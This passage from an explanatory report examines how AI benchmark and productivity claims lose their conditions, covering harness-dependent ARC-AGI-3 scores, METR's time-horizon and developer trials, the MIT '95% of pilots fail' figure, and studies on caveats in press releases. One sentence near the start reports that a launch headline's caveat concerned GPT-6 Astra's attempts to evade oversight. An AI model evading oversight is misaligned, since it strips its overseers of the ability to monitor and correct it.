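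News reports varied in whether they included the condition behind the score. In China, 李 (2026) reported in the headline *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* that Astra had almost full marks on an "AGI test" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can do whatever people can). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*, reported OpenAI's claim of "human parity" on ARC-AGI-3, but the caveat in that headline was about the model's attempts to evade oversight. The Next Web, which published Stan's report, later acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without stating the condition. Buntz (2026) included both results and the reason for the difference in a launch-day headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark...*.

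There is a good argument for each harness. ARC Prize wants to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and thinks a future AGI should manage with a minimal interface. OpenAI argues that people use its settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so a test without them understates what customers get. Any developer can also switch them on. Someone choosing a model for Codex might therefore care more about the 99.9%, and someone comparing companies about the 62.7%. Comparing 99.9% with 7.8% is a poor choice for either purpose, because the two scores come from different harnesses. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result with labels.

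Claims of "human parity" also depend on conditions. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline was the median number of actions among people who completed the level. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that several of the announcement's other figures had changed in Astra's favour. According to The Next Web, Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath dropped from 87.8% to 78% before settling at 83%. A draft sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which matches the result at maximum effort, while the published 99.9% was the result at high effort. A few changes favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI said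 most tests vary by a few points between runs. That is plausible, but it also means that readers should ignore leads of a few points. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy noted that the system card, where OpenAI might have explained its methods, didn't even give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

### Tables assembled from different tests

Marie examined four tables of benchmark scores that companies published with model launches in the first days of September 2026. The tables combined companies' own runs with figures from leaderboards and rivals' announcements, although a reader could assume that one company had run every model in the same way. Reusing a published result is fine if the setup matches. But a company can spend weeks finding the best settings for its own model, and no one does the same for the competitors in its table. The next table shows how three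 companies scored the same models on benchmarks with the same names.

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's figure | OpenAI's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

OpenAI used the offline tasks and the official grading, while Anthropic modified some of the tasks and how they were graded, which explains part of the first row. The jump to around 50% on AutomationBench, a test of office work, is too large to be chance, and Marie suspects a different version, harness or scoring rule. Although Meta's scores were far higher, Opus 5 beats Sol in all three companies' figures.

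A comparison can also depend on which version of a model it includes. Anthropic sells one model both as Claude Fable, which has safeguards against misuse, and as Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of technical work in a command line, Astra scored 57.9%, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 55.8% but behind Mythos 5.1 at 60.9%. OpenAI's table included only Fable. That is the fair comparison for most customers, but anyone asking which company has the most capable model should compare Astra with Mythos. Anthropic's figures have a standard error of up to two points, so the gap between Astra and Fable may be due to chance.

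When Fable's safeguards block a request, a weaker model may answer it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this prevented several independent testers from fully evaluating an earlier version, Fable 5. Some testers now state how they handled it. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Artificial Analysis includes "Max, Default Fallback" in the title of the newest version's entry, so readers can see the effort setting and that the weaker model was allowed to answer.

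The launches of November 2026 followed the same pattern, though some reporters described much of the test setup. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported that Anthropic's new models led on 13 of the 15 lines in the company's own chart, and that several lines had no score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and Carbon scored 41.1%, but Fable ran at its "Xhigh" effort setting and Carbon at medium. Franzen also found in the system card that Fable did worse at maximum effort than at Xhigh, even though the average task at maximum effort cost $44.70. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, wrote that the model performs much better than any earlier Anthropic model. That claim is broader than the chart supports, because the older Opus 5.5 narrowly beat Fable 5.2 in one ranking of office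 work.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later and reported that it beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) kept OpenAI's caveat that Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. Including those tasks might widen or narrow the lead.

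A model's score also depends on the version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in early September. By November, after the company rebuilt the index with harder tasks, the same model scored about 57. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on the old version and Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the newer one, so anyone who compared the two numbers would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped improving.

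### From a success rate to hours of work

Policymakers may find a percentage on an unfamiliar benchmark hard to interpret, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, expresses performance as a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measured or estimated how long skilled people need for each. For each model, they then fitted a curve relating success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

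METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, would succeed at half of the tasks that take a person 4 hours and 49 minutes. Shortening this to "AI can do five hours of work" leaves out the 50% failure rate and the fact that the hours are a person's, since the model may finish much sooner. For an 80% success rate, METR's estimate for the same model was only 27 minutes. On a curve through both points, the model would succeed at roughly 70% of one-hour tasks and a little over 40% of eight-hour ones, so its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer.

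The estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20 hours, partly because the set contained few very long tasks. The tasks were mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In an ordinary job, a person may spend much of the day finding out what a colleague wants, and a horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence of how well a model would do this.

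Choosing a different success rate changes the policy message. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) told governments that AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour. METR's estimates for the best models of late 2025 were close to that at an 80% success rate, but ran to several hours at 50%. The summary keeps the occupation and the word "some", but its only indication of the success rate is "reliably", which suggests a high one. An official who had read about a five-hour time horizon elsewhere could easily think the two sources disagreed.

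### Whether the test measures what the claim describes

Even a fully documented setup doesn't help if the test doesn't measure the claimed ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that their creators had not clearly defined or that researchers define in conflicting ways. Around a quarter used questions chosen partly for convenience, such as those from existing exams. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

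Such weaknesses make it hard to infer a model's ability from its score. If a model can solve a logic puzzle but loses marks for putting the answer in the wrong format, its score partly measures formatting. A model that passes a medical exam has shown medical knowledge, but a doctor also has to examine patients and notice symptoms they don't mention. The review covers published benchmarks rather than the claims companies make with them, so it can't show how many of those claims are wrong.

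SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected test can stop working. Its 500 problems come from real open-source software, and professional programmers screened them for OpenAI in 2024. For over a year, nearly every major model launch included a score on it. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The leading models were already scoring around 80%, so a gain of a few points might have shown only that a model could guess what the faulty tests required.

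The model might also have remembered the answer. OpenAI found that all the leading models it checked, including its own, could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for some tasks, which they must have seen in training. A reader cannot detect either fault from a score of 80%, and the score could be misleading even if the company fully disclosed its version, prompt and harness.

### Why headline scores are still useful

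Benchmark scores are still useful. A buyer can't read a system card of over 200 pages for every model on the market, and a single number allows a quick comparison. Companies such as Artificial Analysis run their own tests on many rival models, which avoids the worst problems of a table compiled from announcements. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 overall but ahead of it in scientific computing and robotics, which could help a buyer choose between them.

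Some results also hold up when someone else repeats the test. Anthropic measured Opus 5 at 52.3% and Fable 5 at 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the public leaderboard lists them at 51.8% and 44.5%. As Chan argues, a large gap between two models is good evidence that the higher scorer is better, but differences in method can easily outweigh a small one. Astra's lead over Sol on ARC-AGI-3 was large in the standard harness, though smaller than OpenAI's table implied.

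The best evidence that model rankings persist on new test data comes from image recognition. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how a neural network's victory on the ImageNet benchmark in 2012 set off the deep learning boom. In 2019 Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original method as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the published scores had overstated how well the models would do on even slightly different pictures. But the models that had done best on the old pictures generally did best on the new ones, so the benchmark was still a good guide to which model to choose.

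Language models do a much wider range of work than image classifiers, so an improvement on one test may not carry over to another. In OpenAI's September table, Astra more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench and nearly tripled it on a set of scientific computing tasks, but on the Intelligence Index it scored 61.2 to Sol's 60.9.

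## Do claims that AI fails lose their conditions too?

Most of the claims traced so far made an AI system look better than its test had shown. Claims that AI fails depend on conditions too. Two such claims spread widely in the summer of 2025, one that AI tools slow programmers down and the other that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail.

### Sixteen developers and their own code

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon estimates. The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code. The developers supplied 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers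 randomly chose the tasks for which AI was allowed. On those tasks, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, or about 23 extra minutes on a two-hour task. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could be very small. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the developers' mistake about their own speed.

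Becker and colleagues wrote that their result doesn't imply that the AI tools of the time were useless in other realistic settings, or that future models would fail to speed up these same developers. Better prompting or further training might have made even the existing models helpful. The researchers thought people starting a small project, or working on code they didn't know, might save a lot of time. Developers lost more time on the tasks they knew best, which is some evidence that familiarity affected the result, but the trial was too small to settle this.

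METR expected people to overgeneralise from its trial. In a post about how it presented the results, METR (2025) explained that it had considered leading with the developers' overestimate, which had stronger support and seemed more likely to hold elsewhere. It decided that this would not do justice to the slowdown it had measured. Because many people would see only the main chart, METR started with the title "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as many conditions as it could, including the developers' experience and the size of the projects.

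Some journalists kept these conditions. Reuters' headline, *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* (2025), includes both "some" and "experienced", and the story's first sentence adds that the developers knew the code. Slashdot (2025) quoted the story under the same headline, including the researchers' caution that they did not expect a slowdown among junior engineers. But Allwork.Space ran the Reuters text under the headline *AI Tools Backfire, Dramatically Slowing Down Senior Programmers, New Study Finds* (2025). "Dramatically" is hard to justify when the interval starts at 2%. A post on a Bucknell University site reused a headline from The Register, *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*, which refers to developers in general, although the post itself described the 16 who took part.

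### How the year went missing

None of these headlines gave the date of the tools, although the paper's title does. This did little harm in July 2025, because readers would correctly assume that the tools were recent. But the same claim misleads readers when someone repeats it a year later.

On 24 July 2026 an account on a Chinese news portal published *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("AI-written code cuts developer efficiency by 19%") (Sina, 2026). The article keeps the number of developers and tasks, the age and size of the projects, and the caveat that junior developers might be less affected. But it leaves out when the trial took place and which versions of Claude the developers used, and it presents the findings as limits of "current" AI tools, although Anthropic had by then released several newer models. The headline also changes the metric slightly, since someone who takes 19% longer over each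 task gets about 16% less done per hour.

METR had published newer results five months earlier, in February 2026. They came from a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with more recent tools (METR, 2026).

| Tools from | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| August 2025 onwards | 10 of the same 16 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
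| August 2025 onwards | 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thought the new figures probably understated the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted large savings. If developers withheld many such tasks, the average would be too low. METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more than in early 2025, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

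People who repeated the update lost conditions in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained about posts that presented the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost, without METR's warnings. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original developers as "essentially unchanged" from the earlier slowdown, when it had gone from tasks taking 19% longer to tasks taking 18% less time. The likely cause is METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%", which meant that tasks took less time but literally describes a slowdown.

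The update also reached fewer people. In *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, Birchtree's blogger remembered the original result being "all over the place" but came across the February post only some time after it appeared.

Newer estimates are more favourable to AI, though they measure different things. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR doubts the size of these gains, partly because developers in its first trial overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

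Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, avoided self-reports by analysing records of work at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They found that the tools raised coding productivity, but the output of finished software did not rise to match. With AI agents, this was because colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back.

### What 95% of companies failed to do

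The claim about corporate pilots comes from Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences and a review of over 300 publicly announced AI projects. The researchers worked between January and June 2025 and called their findings preliminary.

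The nearest thing to a source for the 95% figure is a chart about custom and task-specific AI tools. It shows that 60% of organisations had investigated such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT did far better, as 50% of organisations had piloted them and 40% had implemented them.

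These percentages are also imprecise. According to a note beside the chart, they come from individual interviews. If those were the interviews with the 52 organisations, 5% is two or three organisations, out of about ten that had run a pilot.

A custom tool counted as successful if users or executives had reported a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. But the appendix defines success as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance targets, and says the researchers measured financial returns six months after the pilot. They warned that six months might be too short and could understate success. Large companies typically needed nine months or more to go from a pilot to full implementation, so some may still have been rolling out their tools when returns were measured.

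The conditions started to disappear in the report's own summary. Challapally and colleagues wrote in its first sentence that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return", and two sentences later that 5% of pilots were "extracting millions in value". A pilot that saved a company $200,000 would count as a success under the first description, because its return was above zero, but not under the second.

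Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, gave the claim its best-known form with the Fortune headline "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". She described success as "rapid revenue acceleration", a much narrower test than an effect on productivity or profit. The sample she described, 150 interviews and 350 employees, doesn't match the published report either. She also wrote that tools bought from specialist vendors succeed about 67% of the time. In the report, 67% is the share of those projects that reached deployment, compared with 33% of internally built ones. Deployment is an easier test than a financial return, but any mix of the two groups would have a deployment rate of at least 33%, so "failing" in the headline can't mean that the pilots never went into use.

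Other outlets changed the unit or kept different parts of the report. RCPmag's headline, *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025), refers to investments, but the article's first sentence refers to businesses. Virtualization Review (2025) gave the correct sample and dates. A day after Estrada's story, Fortune (2025) reported another finding, that workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs. Challapally and colleagues thought this unofficial use often brought better returns than the official projects, which readers who saw only the 95% figure would not know. Bordoloi (2025), in *95% Companies Failing with AI?*, was already arguing on 26 August that people had misread the report.

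The claim kept circulating anyway. In July 2026, James (2026) reported it on the space news site Space Daily in *An MIT study found 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots delivered*. In October, Blake (2026) applied it to AI agents in *AI Agent Pilots Fail on Data Integration* and blamed poor data integration. But Challapally and colleagues had recommended agents as a remedy, and the obstacle their respondents rated highest was people's unwillingness to adopt new tools. Blake's headline a month later, *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time* (2026), put the result in the present tense, though the article gives the year of the study.

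| Account | What the figure counts | What success means |
|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues, chart | Organisations, for custom tools | A marked, sustained effect on productivity or profit |
| Their summary, first version | Organisations | Any return |
| Their summary, second version | Pilots | Millions in value |
| Estrada | Pilots | Rapid revenue growth |
| RCPmag, headline | AI investments | A return on the investment |
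| Blake, October | AI agent pilots | A measurable financial return |

Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, tried to reconstruct the 95% figure and concluded that it isn't in the MIT report at all. That is slightly overstated, because the report's summary does contain a sentence about 5% of pilots. But the report has no data to support that sentence, and its chart implies a failure rate of about 75% for pilots of custom tools.

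A newer figure already has the same problem. The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) cites a poll of over 3,000 executives. Blake's November article gives the 25% from the same Deloitte report as a share of organisations, not pilots. The Deloitte figure doesn't confirm the one in four from MIT, or show that pilots became five times as successful in a year.

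### Why old failures mislead

Claims that AI fails lose the date and the model version most easily, and this does more damage to them than to most claims of success. Once one program can find tumours in scans, later programs probably can too, so "AI can find tumours" tends to stay true. "AI can't find tumours" covers every program, including those not yet built, so a single new one can make it false. Claims of success can also go out of date, especially claims that one model beats its rivals, but few readers would expect a ranking to last.

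Gringras and Salahshoor point out that if someone in 2026 cites a 2024 test of a second-tier model, readers learn about a 2023 product when they could be using a 2026 one. In their made-up diagnosis study, a newspaper turns the abstract into "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads both reasonably concludes that language models can't diagnose patients.

The 19% slowdown is still a sound estimate for those 16 developers with early-2025 tools. It is poor evidence for a company deciding in December 2026 whether to buy AI tools for its programmers, because the company can no longer buy those tools and would prefer newer ones.

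An old failure can still be informative if its cause lies outside the model. A more capable model won't necessarily reduce the work of reviewing its code, and it may not stop programmers from misjudging their own speed. The pilots are a mixed case. Challapally and colleagues blamed the failures mainly on tools that didn't learn from feedback or remember context, but ChatGPT's memory feature was still in beta when they wrote, so that explanation could soon be out of date. Staff who dislike new software will be a problem for any model. Anyone who cites an old failure should check what caused it and whether that has changed.

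### Whether success or failure claims lose more

The available evidence doesn't show how often claims that AI fails lose their conditions. The two cases here show that it can happen, but they are well known because they spread so far, so they can't show how common it is. Much of the research on spin defines it as making a result look better, and so wouldn't count a failure that was repeated without its date. Gringras and Salahshoor compared positive and negative papers, but they measured how old the tested models were, not which conditions people dropped when they repeated the results.

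Success claims probably lose more of their conditions overall, because AI companies have large marketing budgets and an incentive to broaden good results. But some people benefit from failure claims too. Project NANDA builds infrastructure for agents, and its researchers named that infrastructure as part of the solution to the failures they described. A finding that existing tools mostly fail made their work look more necessary.

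The closest to a fair comparison of positive and negative claims comes from two METR experiments with similar designs, the first of which found a slowdown of 19% and the second a speedup of 18%. People repeated both results without their conditions, but nobody has counted how many did so for each. A proper test would match positive and negative AI studies by topic, date and prominence, then count how many retellings of each still included the model, the date and the people tested.

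## Do caveats cost a claim attention or trust?

Writers may leave out caveats to get more coverage, since journalists might choose a bold press release over one full of qualifications. If journalists do prefer bold releases, asking writers to keep the conditions attached to AI claims also means asking them to accept less attention.

Samuel, Williams and Gardner interviewed ten British press officers, who all spoke of having to sell research as well as report it accurately (*UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, 2015). Bott, Bratton and colleagues suspect that writers omit caveats because they expect readers to find them confusing or dull (*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, 2019). Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues describe another common fear, that admitting uncertainty makes experts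 look incompetent and lowers public trust in science (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

### Do journalists avoid releases with caveats?

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, combined 534 press releases from leading journals with the 462 university releases from their 2014 study of exaggeration, and looked for caveats about advice and causal claims. One release warned that vitamin D might not itself prevent bowel cancer, because people with high levels may be healthier in general. Only 14% of the releases about correlations included a caveat about cause.

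Journalists covered 63% of the releases with a caveat about cause and 47% of those without one. This doesn't show that caveats attract journalists, since an important study might get both a careful press release and wide coverage. Journalists covered 48% of the releases with a caveat about advice and 56% of those without one, but only 29 releases had such a caveat, so that difference could easily be chance.

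When a press release included a caveat about cause, 46% of the resulting news stories had one too, compared with 10% when it did not. The figures were similar for caveats about advice. Journalists dropped many caveats and seldom added one themselves.

The evidence on whether exaggeration gets a release more coverage is less clear. Among the journals' releases, those with exaggerated advice got less coverage than others (34% against 53%), but those with exaggerated causal claims got more (66% against 49%). The second difference just missed statistical significance, and only 35 releases had exaggerated causal claims. These data don't rule out that exaggeration sometimes increases coverage.

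Sumner and colleagues also warn that journalists might start ignoring caveats if every release had them. Bott and colleagues cite a Dutch study that found slightly less coverage for releases with caveats.

### A trial with real press releases

A randomised trial can separate the effect of a caveat from the effect of the study's importance. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports such a trial. Nine British press offices sent in their health releases shortly before issuing them, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 releases to receive one, both or neither of two edits.

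The first edit matched the headline and main claim to the evidence. If a study had found only a correlation, "drinking wine increases cancer risk" became "drinking wine may increase cancer risk", but the direct wording stayed if the study was an experiment. The second edit added a sentence saying whether the study could establish cause and effect. Releases assigned to neither edit got a harmless change, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". The press offices could reject any suggested edit.

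The researchers then checked 2,257 news items without knowing which edits each release had been assigned. They compared the results once by the edits they had assigned and once by what the releases contained when the press offices sent them out.

| Outcome | Assigned the edit | Not assigned it | Wording present when sent | Wording absent when sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headline matches the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
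| Main claim in the news matches the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| News says whether the study can show cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |
| Release with a statement about cause gets coverage | 53% | 56% | 66% | 52% |

The comparison of releases as sent shows large differences, but it isn't randomised, so they may partly reflect careful press offices choosing different studies or dealing with more careful journalists. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are small, and only the one for headlines was statistically significant. That difference came from the releases assigned both edits, for which 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49% for those assigned the wording edit alone and 52% for those assigned neither.

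News coverage differed so little between the assigned groups partly because their releases were similar. Many drafts already had cautious wording, and press offices rejected about 40% of the suggested statements about cause. About 40% of the releases assigned a statement ended up containing one, compared with 17% of the others. The comparison of releases as sent suggests that a statement in the release makes a statement in the news about 20 percentage points more likely. If so, this 23-point gap should produce a difference of about five points (0.23 × 20) between the assigned groups, which matches the trial's result of 15% against 10%. The small difference is therefore compatible with a large effect, but also with no effect.

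Adams and colleagues found no evidence that caveats reduce coverage, but their trial could have missed a moderate reduction. Releases assigned a statement about cause got coverage three percentage points less often than those that weren't. This could well be chance, but if the added statements caused it, the same arithmetic implies that each one lowered the likelihood of coverage by about 13 points (3 ÷ 0.23). Releases assigned cautious wording in the headline and main claim got coverage at the same rate as those that weren't, 55%.

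### Do readers lose interest?

Bott and colleagues gave people short health stories with no caveat, a general caveat that more research was needed, or a specific caveat that also explained why. On a scale from 0 to 100, the general caveat lowered readers' estimates of the researchers' confidence by 14 points and the specific one by 19. Ratings of interest changed by less than half a point. In a later experiment, a more appealing topic raised interest by about ten points, and a caveat again made almost no difference.

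Editors decide what readers see, so the researchers also asked 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom to pick the newsworthy releases from a set of 20. Caveats had no detectable effect on their choices. Of the 323 reasons the students gave for their decisions on releases with caveats, 17 concerned the caveat or the need for more research. All 17 were reasons for rejection, so a caveat can count against a story, but it rarely seems to determine the choice. Working editors might reject releases over caveats more often than the students did.

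Participants in the reader experiments were paid to click through each story to the end, where the caveat usually was. The results show how people react to a caveat they have read, but not how many would have reached it unpaid.

### Trust in the number and trust in the source

A caveat is supposed to lower trust in a weak claim, but writers fear it will also lower trust in them. Van der Bles and colleagues measured the two kinds of trust separately. They showed 1,122 people a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, either alone, with a range, or with a sentence saying that it was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.5 alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The range barely changed trust in the report's writers, while the sentence lowered it by about 0.4 points.

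Across four such experiments, showing a range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no clear effect on trust in its source. The researchers then tested a range in a live BBC News article, one version of which gave unemployment as "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". A total of 1,531 readers responded across all versions. Those shown the range saw the figure as a little more uncertain than those shown the figure alone, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians behind it about as much. These readers already trusted the statisticians, so the result may not hold for a less trusted source, such as a company describing its own product.

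Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, showed 10,519 people in 12 countries a figure about COVID-19 and found much the same. Giving a range may have slightly reduced trust in the figure but not in its source, while a vague statement of uncertainty could reduce trust in both.

A developer could apply this by reporting "90% (between 86% and 94%)". But such a range usually covers only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of cases. A hospital can't learn from it that all the patients were adults, or that the doctors in the comparison had no reference books. Kerr and colleagues call doubts about the underlying evidence indirect uncertainty, and they did not test it.

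In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevents COVID-19 and varied a label on the quality of the evidence. In the first experiment, trust in the information averaged 4.1 out of 7 with the label "low" and 4.7 with "high". People who saw no label responded much like those who saw "high".

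In that case, the caveat made readers trust the claim less, but only by removing trust that the evidence didn't justify. The result also suggests that if two companies have equally weak evidence and only one admits it, readers may give the other the benefit of the doubt. A company has less reason to fear this if its rivals must disclose the same conditions.

Other research is mixed. Admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest but, to some people, less competent, according to *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*. A review by Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, concludes that the effect on trust depends on the kind of uncertainty and the wording. It also describes an experiment in which people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than officials had first said. Trust in the government's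 representative fell less among those who had heard about the uncertainty at the start. Similarly, a developer whose score drops in an independent test might lose less trust if it stated the conditions early. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on how people respond to repeated messages about uncertainty over time.

### Can press offices change their habits?

Publicity about exaggeration might be enough to change how press offices write. Bratton and colleagues found that the rate of unsupported causal claims in press releases roughly halved after the 2014 study appeared. The coders worked from texts with the years removed, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the fall.

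The study can't show that the publicity caused the drop. The researchers had no comparison group of press offices unaware of the findings, and staff turnover or other criticism of health news could also have changed the wording. The comparison covered only 98 releases. Still, the lower rate in 2015 shows that press offices can write releases with far fewer such claims.

The press offices in the trial by Adams and colleagues were also including caveats more often before anyone edited their work. In 2014 and 2015, under 10% of their releases on observational studies included a caveat about cause, compared with over 30% of the drafts they submitted to the trial. These offices had volunteered, so others may have changed less.

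### When a caveat doesn't help

A caveat can fail to correct the impression left by the rest of the text. Samuel and colleagues showed press officers a newspaper story about using brain scans to communicate with severely brain-injured patients. Most thought it was fair, and one pointed out that it mentioned the research was at an early stage. But some relatives of such patients found the story too optimistic, and one said it suggested they could speak to the patient "through this magic machine".

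Press officers told Samuel and colleagues that they expected caveats in the last paragraph, which many readers never reach. Microsoft likewise put the main limits of its diagnosis test near the end of its announcement. Readers may also skip a long list of caveats and miss the condition that matters along with the trivial ones. The experiments on interest and trust tested a label, a range or a sentence or two, so their reassuring results don't extend to long lists.

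Routine disclaimers such as "more research is needed" are true of almost every study, so they can't help a reader tell a strong result from a weak one. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* criticizes journalists for using stock phrases such as "a single study showed" instead of stating the specific scientific limits.

Readers may respond to the wording of a caveat even when its content is meaningless. Bott and colleagues wrote nonsense caveats, which introduced an irrelevant fact with words such as "one limitation of the research", and readers still perceived the researchers as about six points less confident. They take this as a reason to include a caveat even if readers may not understand it. The result is also concerning, because it means an empty disclaimer can make people doubt a sound result.

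Vague hedging can also hide a firm result. Research described by Poynter, a journalism institute, suggests that reporters may replace precise numbers with words like "roughly" and sometimes understate findings. With the same harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and its predecessor scored 7.8%, so it would be misleading to write that Astra "may have improved". Adams and colleagues avoided this by keeping direct wording for experiments.

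Plain wording helps readers understand uncertainty, but only to a limited extent. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, tested summaries of a trial on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Correct understanding rose from 21% to 37% in the United States and from 42% to 53% in Norway when the summary plainly stated how uncertain the benefit was. When the summary included a margin of error, only between a fifth and about a third of readers interpreted it correctly.

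### From health news to AI claims

None of these studies tested claims about AI. They mostly concerned health research and official statistics, where the source is often a university or a public body. A company announcing a model wants customers as well as press coverage, and a caveat could reduce sales even if it doesn't bore readers.

Most of the caveats warned readers to be less sure of a finding, whereas many conditions on AI claims limit where a finding applies. Someone who learns that Workado's detector was trained only on academic writing should avoid using it on marketing copy, not just trust its maker a little less. Ratings of confidence and trust can't show whether readers would limit their use in this way.

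An experiment could test this by showing buyers the detector's accuracy with and without the words "on academic writing", then asking which documents they would check with it. Another could give drivers a crash figure with and without the condition that a person was supervising the car, then measure how closely they watch the road in a simulator.

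## Which reporting rules keep conditions attached?

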